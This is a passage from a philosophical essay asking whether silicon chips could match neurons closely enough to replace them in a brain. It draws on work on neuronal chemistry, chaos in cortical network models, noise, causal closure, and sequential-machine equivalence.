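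Gjorgievska and Giugliano (2022), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Cell Excitability by Optogenetics in Ex Vivo Neuronal Cultures*, made cultured neurons sensitive to light and stimulated them with repeated flashes. Over long observation periods, the probability of a spike fluctuated in a pattern with a long memory, which they took to show that past stimuli significantly affect a cell's behavior. They also found large differences between cells that biologists normally put in one category. If that holds in the brain, surgeons would have to fit each chip to the individual neuron it replaced, rather than use a standard chip for each type of cell.

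Cultured neurons are an imperfect guide here because, as Cao warns, they grow among different chemical signals and so have unusual sets of receptors. But Godfrey-Smith also cites an experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia* in which repeating the same sensory stimulus produced varying responses, so the variation doesn't seem to be peculiar to cultures.

A chip could reproduce the growing delay by storing one extra number that rises a little at each spike and falls again during rest. Long memory takes more, because a number that fades at a single rate loses the trace of past activity too quickly. The chip could instead store several numbers that fade at different rates. Eight of them, with time constants of 1 ms, 10 ms, 100 ms and so on up to 10 million ms, would cover everything from a millisecond to nearly three hours. This is not much for a computer to store. The chip would then have fluctuations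 of the right general kind, but not necessarily the same spikes at the same moments as the neuron.

A neuron's exact spikes matter less if, as Chalmers proposes, its random variation sets the tolerance for a replacement. In *The Conscious Mind*, he argues that noise makes a biological system's output vary within a range. An artificial part that stays within that range does as well as the biological system can reliably do, since the cell could just as easily have produced the same output. Godfrey-Smith answers that looking at single operations misses how a neuron's history accumulates and compounds. He seems right about a chip with fixed rules, because the range shifts as the cell changes and the chip would not shift with it. A chip whose range shifted in the same way would avoid the objection. It would have to copy the effects of history but could have its own noise.

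### What leaves the cell besides spikes

The neighbours of a neuron depend on more than its spikes. Among other things, a working neuron gives out:

- potassium ions, which leave the cell during each spike and make nearby cells easier to excite until glia absorb them;
- nitric oxide, which spreads to other neurons, glia and blood vessels;
- ATP, which acts as a signal outside the cell, both directly and after it breaks down into adenosine;
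- transmitter from its dendrites;
- electric current and small molecules, through gap junctions;
- chemical signals that widen nearby blood vessels and so bring more blood to active tissue;
- proteins that keep synapses in place and help neighbouring cells survive;
- heat, carbon dioxide and a weak electric field.

Cao suggests also counting changes inside the cell as outputs, because a unit that alters its own state will respond differently later.

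These outputs complicate Chalmers's gradual scenario, in which digital links connect neighbouring chips and biochemistry remains only at the edge of the silicon region. A digital link can replace a synapse, which carries a signal from one known cell to another, but nitric oxide spreads to everything within reach. If living blood vessels still run through the silicon region, as they must if they supply tissue beyond it, the chips beside them have to keep producing and absorbing real molecules. Biochemistry would then remain wherever there was a vessel. The surgeons could replace the vessels too, but then they would be replacing more than the brain's signalling parts.

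### What disturbs a chip

A match can also fail because the chip responds to something that does not affect the neuron. For example, a flat battery stops a chip at once, while the neuron next to it keeps living on glucose. The strong magnetic field of an MRI scanner can disrupt electronic devices but has little effect on brain cells.

Radiation can flip a stored bit. Suppose a chip stores the strength of a synapse as an eight-digit binary number, and the number is 20, or 00010100. If a particle flips the first digit, the number becomes 10010100, or 148, and the synapse is more than seven times as strong. In a neuron, the strength of a synapse depends on many molecules, so a particle that destroys one of them changes the strength only slightly. A large dose of radiation will still harm a neuron.

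A chip can even fail because it has been running too long. If it counts milliseconds with a 32-digit binary number, the count returns to zero after 2^32 ms, or 49.7 days. Unless the programmer has allowed for this, the chip may then treat an input from a moment ago as weeks old, a fault that would not show up in a month-long test.

Engineers can reduce these risks with backup power, shielding and codes that detect and correct flipped bits. To match a neuron, a chip needs this kind of protection, and it also has to respond to many things that don't normally affect electronics.

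### Whether function dictates the material

Cao argues that the richness of a neuron's inputs and outputs counts against multiple realizability. She treats Putnam's claim as an empirical bet and thinks the odds have become much worse, because neuroscientists now know of so many important brain activities besides all-or-nothing electrical signals. The function of a part limits what it can be made of. A mousetrap can be made from a fairly wide range of materials because it has one simple job, whereas a neuron has many jobs at once, and any replacement has to do all of them.

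Cao adds that evolution has tangled the brain's metabolism together with its information processing. ATP (adenosine triphosphate), for example, is both the cell's fuel and a signal to other cells. Neurons also have receptors that respond to guanosine, a close chemical relative of adenosine, but she notes that only some of the effects overlap. If a cell ran on the corresponding guanosine compound instead of ATP, it would not send quite the same signals, so we would have to alter the receptors as well. Those receptors affect other processes, which we might then have to alter too.

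Cao uses the example of a green brain to show that the materials needed for a function can also bring properties that have no function. A brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functional properties, but probably no combination of materials would both look green and do everything a brain does.

For Cao, biology matters because of what it does, not because living matter has a special ingredient that a functional copy would lack. Pelczar contrasts her with Ned Block, who thinks biology may contribute something to consciousness beyond its functions. Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle. Perhaps any system with the same organization would have the same experiences, but only biological systems could have that organization.

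The philosopher Michael Tye wrote that there seemed no reason why silicon chips could not duplicate the input-output functions of neurons. In his reply, published in the volume *Blockheads!* (2018), Block said that seeping transmitters and gap junctions might be difficult or impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space". A room full of computers might calculate the effects of a gap junction correctly, but it wouldn't fit in the space left by a neuron, and its results would be useless to neighboring cells if they arrived too late. Block's main objection, however, was that the replacement argument begs the question.

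The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* reports his view that real neurons fire for metabolic and chemical reasons, which the simplified neurons of McCulloch and Pitts leave out. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* concludes that a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism. That seems correct, but it doesn't by itself establish Seth's conclusion. If low energy makes a neuron fire less, a chip could contain a variable for energy and fire less when the variable is low. To rule this out, one has to argue either that including all such variables would be impossible or that a variable for metabolism can't stand in for metabolism itself.

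Cao's argument is strongest against an exact duplicate of everything a brain does. She says she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because fewer functional properties matter in those cases. How tightly function constrains the material therefore depends on how much we include in the function. If we include every effect in the inventory above, it is not surprising that only something very like a neuron could perform it.

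### The cost of a copy

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asks what we could feasibly build. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for all the capacities scientists have found in the system and that we could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. By "feasibly" she means with the resources humans could reasonably expect to have, leaving aside speculative technology.

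Cao thinks descriptions of the brain tend to meet one condition but not the other. An artificial neural network runs easily on silicon but omits the chemistry, so it reproduces only some of what the brain area does. A description that included the molecular signals might account for everything, but running it would take too much computation. She notes that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

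Chirimuuta also argues that the missing details are likely to matter. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured efficient ways of signalling, and the most efficient way is to use whatever properties the material already has. For comparison, an arm used for signalling carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and much more if every angle an observer can distinguish counts. But the richer code depends on how arms move, so it would be hard to transfer to a flag or a candle. If the fine details of neurons made no difference to their function, she argues, the brain would be wasting most of its capacity for signalling, and a brain that wasteful could not have evolved.

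This gives us a reason to expect that many details matter, though perhaps not most of them. An organism also has to keep working when it is hot, hungry or slightly ill, and one way to do this is for its behaviour to be insensitive to small chemical changes. Chirimuuta similarly wrote, in a 2018 review that Cao quotes, that biological systems keep their functions stable through constant disturbance, and that living material could be crucial to the nervous system's functions even though those functions are multiply realized. In the 2026 paper she mentions research in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

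The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that arguments like these misunderstand medium independence. She argues that computing means implementing a formal system, which doesn't depend on any particular material, even if the material affects how a given brain implements it. Chirimuuta replies that engineers built digital computers to implement formal systems, whereas nobody built the brain for that purpose. Her second reply, the relevant one for a surgeon replacing neurons with chips, is that even if the brain does implement a formal system, that hardly helps if the alternative version would need a data centre the size of Asia.

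Thagard argues from energy more directly. Real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on material substrates and substrate independence is false. He admits that this isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not be transitive, and he concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. The argument is also ambiguous between needing some material substrate and needing a particular one. A mill needs a material source of power, but that source can be wind or water. To show that thinking needs a particular substrate, one has to show that the alternatives can't supply enough energy or use it efficiently enough.

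This seems to be a real difficulty, judging by some rough figures. Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts. That is about 0.2 billionths of a watt for each of the 86 billion neurons that Thagard mentions, even if we ignore the glia. Thagard's example of an efficient brain-like chip is IBM's TrueNorth, from 2015, which has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Each artificial neuron therefore uses 70 billionths of a watt, about 350 times as much as a real one. At that rate, 86 billion of them would use about 6 kilowatts, and the heat would quickly destroy any living tissue left in the skull. Newer chips may do better, but TrueNorth's neurons are simple spiking units with no chemical sensors, and every additional input would use more power.

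### Adding sensors and simulating the rest

The natural reply is that engineers can add whatever is missing. They can give the chip a sensor for each chemical, program it to calculate what the inside of the cell would have done, and attach devices that release the right substances. Chalmers gives this reply in his book *Reality+*, saying that the simulation will include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a small step in this direction, an artificial synapse whose connection strength changes in response to dopamine from living cells.

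For some inputs the reply works well. The chip could account for a mild fever with a thermometer and one multiplication. It could also represent the nitric oxide in a cell with a single number *n*, which changes at the rate *a* − *kn*, where *a* is the rate of arrival from outside and *k* determines how quickly the molecules disappear. This needs a nitric oxide sensor and a few calculations per step, not a simulation of every molecule. Cao's example of the two proteins is a good reason not to simulate cells atom by atom, but many influences on a neuron may be simple to summarize.

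A neuron's responses to drugs are much harder to duplicate, because they depend on how each drug molecule fits thousands of kinds of protein. A chip with sensors for every drug known today would not respond to one first made next year, whereas the neuron would respond immediately. To respond correctly, the chip would have to work out the new molecule's structure and calculate how it would bind to each of the neuron's proteins. It would be far easier to put the real proteins on the chip's surface, but proteins wear out, so the chip would also need a way to replace them.

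Simulation can't supply the chemical outputs either. A computer can calculate how much nitric oxide a cell would have made, but the blood vessel next to it needs actual nitric oxide. The chip must therefore store nitric oxide or make it from raw materials. Any store eventually runs out, so the chip would have to take in new materials from the blood. A chip that does this for every substance a neuron releases has something close to a metabolism.

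This makes sense of Chirimuuta's 2024 remark, quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". She added that building one would fall well outside Chalmers's scenarios of electronic substitution.

### Whether the details matter to thinking

The other reply is that most of these influences have nothing to do with cognition. A cell needs oxygen to function, but we don't usually count its oxygen supply as part of cognition. Pelczar himself holds that a system with the same input-output properties as your brain has the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. If so, the chemistry of neurons deep inside the brain matters only through its effects on the cells that send signals out to the body.

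*Is the mind a program?* gives a useful test of whether lower-level details are irrelevant to a description of the brain. If the description mentions only which neurons are spiking, we should be able to predict later spikes from earlier ones without knowing, for example, where a transmitter has drifted. A description limited to spikes fairly clearly fails this test because of dopamine. Two neurons can have the same recent spikes and receive the same spikes from other cells, yet respond differently because there is more dopamine around one of them. We could add dopamine levels to the description, and then perhaps nitric oxide and temperature, but nobody knows how much we would have to add before the predictions were good enough.

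*No software/hardware separation in the brain* defends a longer list on grounds of probability. The case for any single mechanism may be weak, but there are so many that at least one is likely to matter. If 20 mechanisms each had an independent 10 percent chance of mattering, the probability that at least one mattered would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. A critic in the discussion of that post replies that the argument must also show that the mechanisms that matter would take a lot of computation to simulate. The critic expects that a simulation could capture enough of them, in simplified form, to produce a person who behaved normally, or at least no more strangely than someone who badly needed sleep.

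This seems the right thing to disagree about. A mechanism can be important without having a complicated effect, and the examples of temperature and nitric oxide suggest that some important influences could be easy to include. But the sleep-deprived standard requires only roughly normal behaviour, which is much less than Chalmers's requirement that each component match.

If designers leave out an input that affects neurons, the replacement chip will therefore respond differently whenever that input varies. If they include every input, along with the cell's history and its chemical outputs, the chip approaches the neuron in complexity. It also begins to need some of the neuron's own materials, because it has to recognise molecules by their shape and produce real ones. Complexity alone wouldn't make the chip biological, since a very complicated device can still be made entirely of silicon.

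Between these extremes, a designer might include spikes, the main transmitters, dopamine, temperature and a few slowly fading traces of past activity, but omit the response to unfamiliar drugs. Such a chip might work well in a patient for years, then fail to respond as a neuron would when a doctor prescribed a new drug. It would be a loose match for the neuron, and we could state in advance which inputs it leaves out.

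## How small differences spread through a brain

A chip in a brain sends its output to thousands of other cells, whose output eventually returns to it in what engineers call a closed loop. If the chip spikes slightly late, the cells it acts on may spike late too, and its next inputs will then differ from those the neuron it replaced would have received. To know whether the whole brain still does the same thing, we have to know how such differences change as they go round the loop.

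### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose two copies of a neuron start with voltages 1 mV apart, then receive the same input, which is too weak to make either spike. Both membranes leak charge, which pulls their voltages towards the same value. If the leak has a time constant of 10 ms, the gap falls to 0.37 mV after 10 ms and to less than 0.01 mV after 50 ms.

But suppose a stronger input takes one copy just past its threshold and leaves the other just short of it. One copy then spikes and the other doesn't, though their voltages differ only slightly. Thousands of other cells receive different input as a result, and some of them will be close to their own thresholds.

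For small differences, we can summarise both cases as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where δ₀ is the initial difference and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. A network has many such exponents, because its state can vary in many directions. If the largest is positive, almost any small difference will grow, and the network is chaotic. If they are all negative, small differences die out. The growth can't continue forever, since two runs of a network can't get much further apart than two unrelated states of that network.

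In a made-up case, a chip introduces a timing error of 0.01 ms, and the error doubles every 50 ms (a λ of about 14 per second). After ten doublings the error is 0.01 × 2^10, or 10.24 ms, so it passes 10 ms after about half a second. A more accurate chip would help little. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would delay reaching 10 ms by only about half a second, and making it a million times smaller would delay it by about one second.

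Suppose instead that the network halves any existing error every 50 ms, while the chip adds a new error of 0.01 ms each time. The total error rises from 0.01 to 0.015 to 0.0175 ms and levels off at 0.02 ms. In this case, an imperfect chip can stay within a small tolerance indefinitely.

Researchers can build networks of the second kind, though the evidence about the cortex is more complicated. *The geometry of robustness in spiking neural networks* describes one such network, which starts with ten neurons that coordinate their spikes to correct errors in a shared output. The network kept producing the right oscillation as disturbances accumulated, including random changes of up to 5 percent in all its synaptic strengths. An ordinary trained network did much worse under varied disturbances.

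### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the cells it connects to, and detectably raises the firing rate of the local network. Their theoretical analysis implied that this amplification makes a cell's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, which depends on the number of spikes rather than their exact timing.

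If each of those 28 spikes produced 28 more, there would be over 17 million after five steps. Presumably this doesn't happen because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory cells, which prevent other spikes. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* uses *m* for the mean number of spikes that one extra spike triggers. If *m* is below 1 after allowing for inhibition, the cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *m*) spikes, including the first. That average is ten if *m* is 0.9. But the number of spikes can return to normal while their pattern stays different.

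Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, showed how a small difference spreads through the million-neuron model that Brinz took as his main brain example. They turned off all noise and ran the model twice from the same state, adding one spike to a neuron in the frontal cortex in the second run. The overall electrical activity looked similar at first, then diverged over a few hundred milliseconds. Extra and missing spikes eventually changed the activity of every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and on average the runs took 400 ms to differ by one standard deviation. A single extra synaptic input, a weaker disturbance than a spike, often had no effect on the network.

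*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a similar comparison in a model with 3.5 million neurons, where the effects of one added spike reached every area in less than 50 ms. That is only the time it took for each area to have a spike more or fewer than it would have had without the added one, so the difference could still have been very small.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a much more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Even when they gave both runs the same random events, adding one spike to one of them led to completely different activity. So did a tiny pulse of current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 ms. These timing shifts are more like the errors of an imperfect chip, which might produce every spike but slightly mistime it.

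They then broke the loop by recording each neuron's inputs and replaying them, so that changes in its output could no longer affect what it received. Now the extra spike and the pulse caused only small, temporary disturbances. The chaos therefore came from the network, not the individual neurons. A chip could do well on recorded inputs and still change the course of a brain's activity when installed.

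In living animals, researchers can make a neuron spike but can't rerun the same moment without the spike, so they have to average over many trials. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports experiments that used light to activate single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice while monitoring 100 to 300 of each neuron's neighbours. About 15 percent of the neighbours spiked more within 132 ms, and fewer than 1 percent spiked less, though responses varied a lot between trials. A later version of the paper estimates that a neuron connects directly to fewer than 16 of 200 neighbours. Since 15 percent of 200 is 30, part of the effect probably travelled through other cells. Each flash lasted 100 ms and may have caused several spikes, so the disturbance was larger than the single spike in the simulations.

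It is less clear how often one neuron changes behaviour. *The Effect of Single Pyramidal Neuron Firing Within Layer 2/3* describes the findings as partly conflicting. One study suggested that several dozen neurons have to be active together to drive behaviour in a task in mice, while others found that stimulating a single cell could move a rat's whisker or affect the rat's response to touch.

### Networks that resist small errors

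In *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, Monteforte and Wolf (2012) replied to London and colleagues with a minimal model of a cortical circuit. All of the model's Lyapunov exponents are negative, so sufficiently small errors shrink. Yet stopping one spike from reaching its targets typically puts the whole network on a different path. Monteforte and Wolf explain this by picturing a tube around each path the network could take. A disturbance that stays inside the tube fades, but one that crosses into another tube leads to a path that separates exponentially from the first. They also found that stopping one spike has only a very weak effect on the overall firing rate, even though it scrambles the detailed pattern of spikes.

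In such a network, a chip that missed one spike would do lasting harm, but one that spiked very slightly late might not. The tubes get narrower as the network gains neurons and connections, though, and in a network as large as a brain they might be too narrow to contain the timing errors of any realistic chip.

This model behaves differently from that of Nolte and colleagues, in which shifts of less than 0.05 ms also grew. One possible reason for such differences is how abruptly the model neurons begin a spike. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied this property in simulated networks while leaving the neurons' behaviour below threshold almost unchanged. A neuron is most sensitive to input while its voltage is rising steeply. A sharper start makes this phase more unstable, but also shorter, so another cell's spike is less likely to arrive during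 it. As they made the start of the spike sharper, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose and then fell to zero, beyond which the network was stable. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharply the spikes began.

Throughout these changes, the neurons' average firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes stayed nearly the same. Two networks could therefore have almost identical spike statistics, yet a small disturbance could die out in one and spread through the other. We have to disturb a silicon replacement, not just observe its ordinary activity, to find out whether it responds to disturbances as the original would.

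There is also some evidence against London and colleagues' conclusion about noise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice actively moving their whiskers against objects. More than 70 percent of the spikes came within millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would in a Poisson process, where spikes occur independently and the variance equals the mean. It often varied as little as is mathematically possible. For example, if a cell averages half a spike per touch, the variance is 0.5 for a Poisson process but 0.25 for a cell that always fires either zero spikes or one, which is the minimum for whole numbers.

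Simulations by Nolte and colleagues suggest how precise responses and chaos can coexist. They gave their model the same whisker signals on every run through the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. A small group of neurons spiked at almost exactly the same times in each run, although the thalamus supplied only 7 percent of the connections to neurons in layer 4 and a smaller share in the deeper layers. For most neurons, this reliability depended on the network's own connections, the same ones that amplified errors. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* describes a simpler model in which a stimulus likewise suppresses chaos and makes trials more alike.

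Even with the whisker signals, two runs that began in the same state soon became no more alike than any other two runs with the same stimulus. The input controlled part of the activity, but differences in the rest grew as fast as before. We should expect a slightly imperfect chip to disrupt a patient's response to a touch less than the exact course of her thoughts while she lies quietly in the dark.

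### One trajectory or a distribution of trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states a system goes through. A silicon brain could match a biological one by following the same trajectory, or by having the same distribution of trajectories, meaning that each possible trajectory is as likely in the silicon brain as in the original.

Nolte and colleagues in effect ran a control experiment for the first standard. They saved the complete state of their model, noise included, and resumed it twice with different random events in each run. Within 20 ms, the average voltage difference between the two runs had passed half of its eventual value. After about 400 ms, they could no longer detect any sign that the runs had begun in the same state.

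The main cause was the randomness of synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse may or may not make it release transmitter. Between certain large cortical neurons, the probability of release is about 50 percent in brain slices and perhaps 10 percent in a living animal. If real brains resemble the model, a biological brain that we could rewind would not repeat its own trajectory for even half a second, so a copy that also failed to repeat it would be doing no worse than the original.

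So it seems fair to require only that the distributions match. In the definition of loose identity, we can replace the outputs with probability distributions over outputs and let *d* be the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event. If a neuron spikes in response to 60 percent of a certain type of input and its chip to 58 percent, *d* is at least 0.02.

A brain's noise consists of physical events, so strict functional identity may well require a duplicate to copy the noise too. But the same brain would fail that standard on a second run, because its noise would differ, so it is a strange standard to apply to a chip.

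Matching a distribution is still harder than matching averages. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter for a random half of its spikes, and a chip releases it for every second spike. Both release it half the time, but on the spike after a release, the synapse has a 50 percent chance of releasing again while the chip has none. To match the distribution, the chip must have the same probability of release as the synapse, given what has already happened.

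The random releases of an artificial synapse must also have the right relationship to those of other artificial synapses. If 100 synapses each release at random half the time, independently of one another, usually between about 40 and 60 will release together. If a designer saves money by running 100 artificial synapses from one random number generator, either all of them will release or none will. Each would pass a test by itself, but together they would give the next neuron a very different input.

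Izhikevich and Edelman saw two ways to interpret their result. It could mean that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and that we should consider firing patterns only statistically, or that every spike matters in shaping the brain's state at a particular moment. These interpretations seem compatible. Even if a spike can change what a person does next, a faithful copy need not produce that spike, because the original might not have produced it on another run either.

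### Chalmers's argument from noise

This is close to Chalmers's argument that a replacement only has to stay within the range of results that a neuron's own noise allows. Nolte and colleagues' work gives some idea of how wide that range might be. They added artificial noise to the neurons in their model and found that it had to make the voltages vary by more than about 1 mV before the network diverged faster than it already did from synaptic noise. In their model, then, smaller random errors would not make the network diverge faster.

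But a device can stay in the band at each step without matching the distribution. For example, a device that always gives heads never leaves the band, because heads is a possible result of every toss of a fair coin. After 20 tosses, it has given 20 heads in a row, which a fair coin would do about once in a million attempts.

Similarly, suppose that a neuron's spikes vary around their average time with a standard deviation of 0.5 ms, and that a chip always fires 0.5 ms later than that average. Any one of the chip's spikes could have come from the neuron. In a chain of 20 neurons, the random errors partly cancel, so the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 ms. The delays in a chain of 20 chips add up to 10 ms, which is far outside the biological chain's usual range.

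Learning is one way the accumulation that Godfrey-Smith warns about could happen. A synapse might, for example, gain 0.1 percent of its original strength whenever its input arrives just before the cell spikes, and lose the same amount whenever the input arrives just after. If both are equally likely, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and after 10,000 pairings the synapse will typically have changed by about 10 percent in one direction or the other. A chip that spikes slightly late gives its inputs a little more time to arrive first. If this makes 52 percent of them early and 48 percent late, a delay that is harmless on any one occasion will lastingly change how the brain works, strengthening the synapse by about 40 percent on average over the same 10,000 pairings.

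These numbers are made up, and a real brain would probably limit the damage. Cells adjust their own sensitivity, and a network that corrects errors might compensate for a chip that is always late. But a designer who relied on Chalmers's argument couldn't assume this, and would have to remove the bias as well as keep each error small.

But accumulated differences alone don't show that a copy has failed. Godfrey-Smith says the right comparison is between a history in which the neurons stay in place and one in which surgeons replace them, and that these will differ. They surely will, but so would two histories in which the neurons stay in place, and learning would store those differences too. The 10 percent change in the synapse is an example. His objection therefore works only against a replacement whose effects accumulate in a direction, or to an extent, that is unlikely in the original brain.

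Godfrey-Smith also thinks that noise doesn't justify a looser standard of functional identity, because the role of noise is itself a functional feature of living systems, and one that separates them from computers. This is a good objection to a chip that always produces the neuron's average response, because that chip would be too regular. A chip with its own source of randomness could avoid the problem if the designer knew which probabilities to give it.

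### Whether spikes form a closed level

We can treat everything below the level of spikes as noise only if we can leave it out of our description of the brain. *Is the mind a program?* holds that a program of the mind would need a level of description that is simple enough to simulate, includes everything that makes a difference to experience, and is causally closed. A level is causally closed if physical states that look the same at that level always lead to states that also look the same at that level. We have already seen that the level of spikes alone is not closed, because of dopamine.

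Chaos makes the test much harder to pass. If shifting spikes by a twentieth of a millisecond eventually changes the whole pattern, then omitting any detail that can shift them that much will eventually make the predictions wrong. Such details could include a slight change in temperature or the position of a few transmitter molecules.

One commenter on the post objects that hardly any interesting system is perfectly closed, since a wiring fault in a laptop affects its behaviour even though no abstract model of the laptop would include it. The post's author agrees that closure comes in degrees. Another commenter suggests that 99.9 percent closure, or perhaps 95, might be enough. These percentages mean little without a length of time. If a description has a 99.9 percent chance of staying accurate through each millisecond, and never becomes accurate again after an error, its chance of still being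 accurate after a second is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

Computers come close to closure because their circuits correct small errors. A gate that receives 0.9 volts instead of 1 volt still puts out a full 1 volt, so the error disappears before the next step. Similarly, the height of a neuron's spike hardly depends on how far the input exceeded the threshold. But the neuron doesn't correct the spike's timing in this way, so small timing errors can survive and grow.

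The post argues that brains faced no evolutionary pressure to separate levels cleanly. Engineers want one program to run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program, and keeping the levels separate takes energy. But organisms also benefit from being insensitive to small chemical changes. Similarly, a third commenter says that leaving ATP, the cell's fuel, out of a simulation might change a few spikes, but the brain may have enough redundancy to compute the same functions anyway.

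If we need only the right distribution, closure can be weaker. The description doesn't have to predict which spikes will make a synapse release transmitter, only the probability that each one will. This works for details whose effects are brief and independent from one synapse to the next, but not for dopamine, whose effects last longer and reach many cells at once.

A momentary fluctuation in ATP in one part of a cell may be just noise. But adenosine, which forms from ATP, seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. If a simulation replaced adenosine with random variation around a fixed average, it might produce very realistic activity for a few minutes, but the simulated person would not get sleepier as the day went on.

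## Limiting the inputs over which two systems must agree

A chip that would respond wrongly to an anaesthetic might still match its neuron perfectly in a patient who is never given an anaesthetic. So we could narrow the input class *C* instead of building a better chip.

If two systems agree over a class of inputs, they also agree over every smaller class inside it, because every input history in the smaller class is also in the larger one. But two systems that agree over a small class can still differ on anything outside it.

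### A unit that has to recover

Suppose two units each receive a 1 or a 0 at every time step and immediately output a 1 or a 0. Unit A outputs 1 whenever its input is 1. Unit B outputs 1 only when its current input is 1 and its previous input was 0, like a cell that must recover after firing. We treat the input before the first step as 0.

Given 1,0,1, both units output 1,0,1. Given 1,1, A outputs 1,1 and B outputs 1,0. They agree on exactly the sequences without adjacent 1s. Each of these ends either in 0, which can follow any such sequence one step shorter, or in 0,1, which can follow any such sequence two steps shorter. The number of such sequences at each length is therefore the sum of the numbers at the two previous lengths. There are 2 sequences of one step, 3 of two steps, then 5, 8, 13 and so on, up to 144 of ten steps. A and B therefore match on 144 of the 1,024 possible ten-step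 sequences, or about 14 percent.

Now we feed each unit's output back to it, so that its next input is 1 if either the outside signal or its own last output is 1. The outside signal is 1, 0, 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A keeps itself on forever, while B gives a single pulse. The outside signal never had adjacent 1s, but each unit's first output came back as its second input, so both units received 1,1, on which they differ. In this loop they agree on only 2 of the 1,024 possible ten-step outside signals. One has no 1s, and the other has its only 1 at the last step, too late for the output to return as input.

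Limiting the inputs to a whole system doesn't limit the inputs to its parts. Even in a dim, quiet room, most of a patient's cortical neurons get nearly all their input from other neurons, as in Nolte and colleagues' model of rat cortex. Cells can also change a signal without being connected in a loop. If a cell responds to each pulse with two, an outside signal of 1,0,0 will reach the next cell as 1,1,0.

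### A late pulse

Some loops are harmless. Suppose an output takes two steps to return to the unit instead of one, and outside pulses arrive only on odd-numbered steps. Every 1 then reaches the unit on an odd-numbered step, so the unit never receives 1s on consecutive steps, and A and B match indefinitely.

But this depends on the units keeping time. Suppose B is a neuron, A is the chip that replaces it, and our tolerance allows a pulse to be one step late. Outside pulses arrive at steps 1 and 5, and the chip is late only once, on its first pulse.

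| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of A, on time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input to A, late once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of A, late once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The late pulse comes back at step 4, just before the outside pulse at step 5. The chip now receives adjacent 1s for the first time, and from then on it never turns off. If B had been late in the same way, it would have fallen silent after step 4 until the next outside pulse.

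So a difference small enough to pass our test can lead to inputs outside the class for which the two systems agree. If a system's outputs affect its later inputs, the class must include a margin of extra inputs, so that the chip also responds correctly to those that arrive after a small error. That margin might have to be very wide in a brain where small errors grow, as they do in some of the simulated circuits.

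Narrow input classes also cause problems when a unit is replaced more than once. Suppose unit D needs two steps to recover, so it outputs 1 only if its input is 1 and its last two inputs were both 0. B and D match on the 351 ten-step sequences that never contain 1,0,1. A and D match on only 60, those in both the A–B and B–D classes. Each replacement might pass a test over its own reasonable class, yet the last unit would match the first only on sequences that belong to every class.

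### Machines with restricted inputs

In electronic engineering, when one machine receives all its input from another, some input sequences may never reach it. *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions* (Kim and Newborn, 1972) gives a procedure for simplifying the receiving machine in such cases.

*Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2021) explains a method for simplifying a machine that receives its inputs from another, driving machine, and proposes a faster version. We first find every sequence that the driving machine can output. We then keep the receiving machine's responses to those sequences and treat its responses to all others as undefined. Finally, we look for the smallest machine that gives the responses we kept. A replacement leaves the pair's behaviour unchanged exactly when it matches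 the original on every sequence the driving machine can output.

For example, unit B's outputs never contain adjacent 1s. If a B unit drives a second unit, the pair will behave the same on all 1,024 ten-step inputs whether the second unit is A or B. The procedure would use A in the second position because A is simpler, since it doesn't have to remember its last input.

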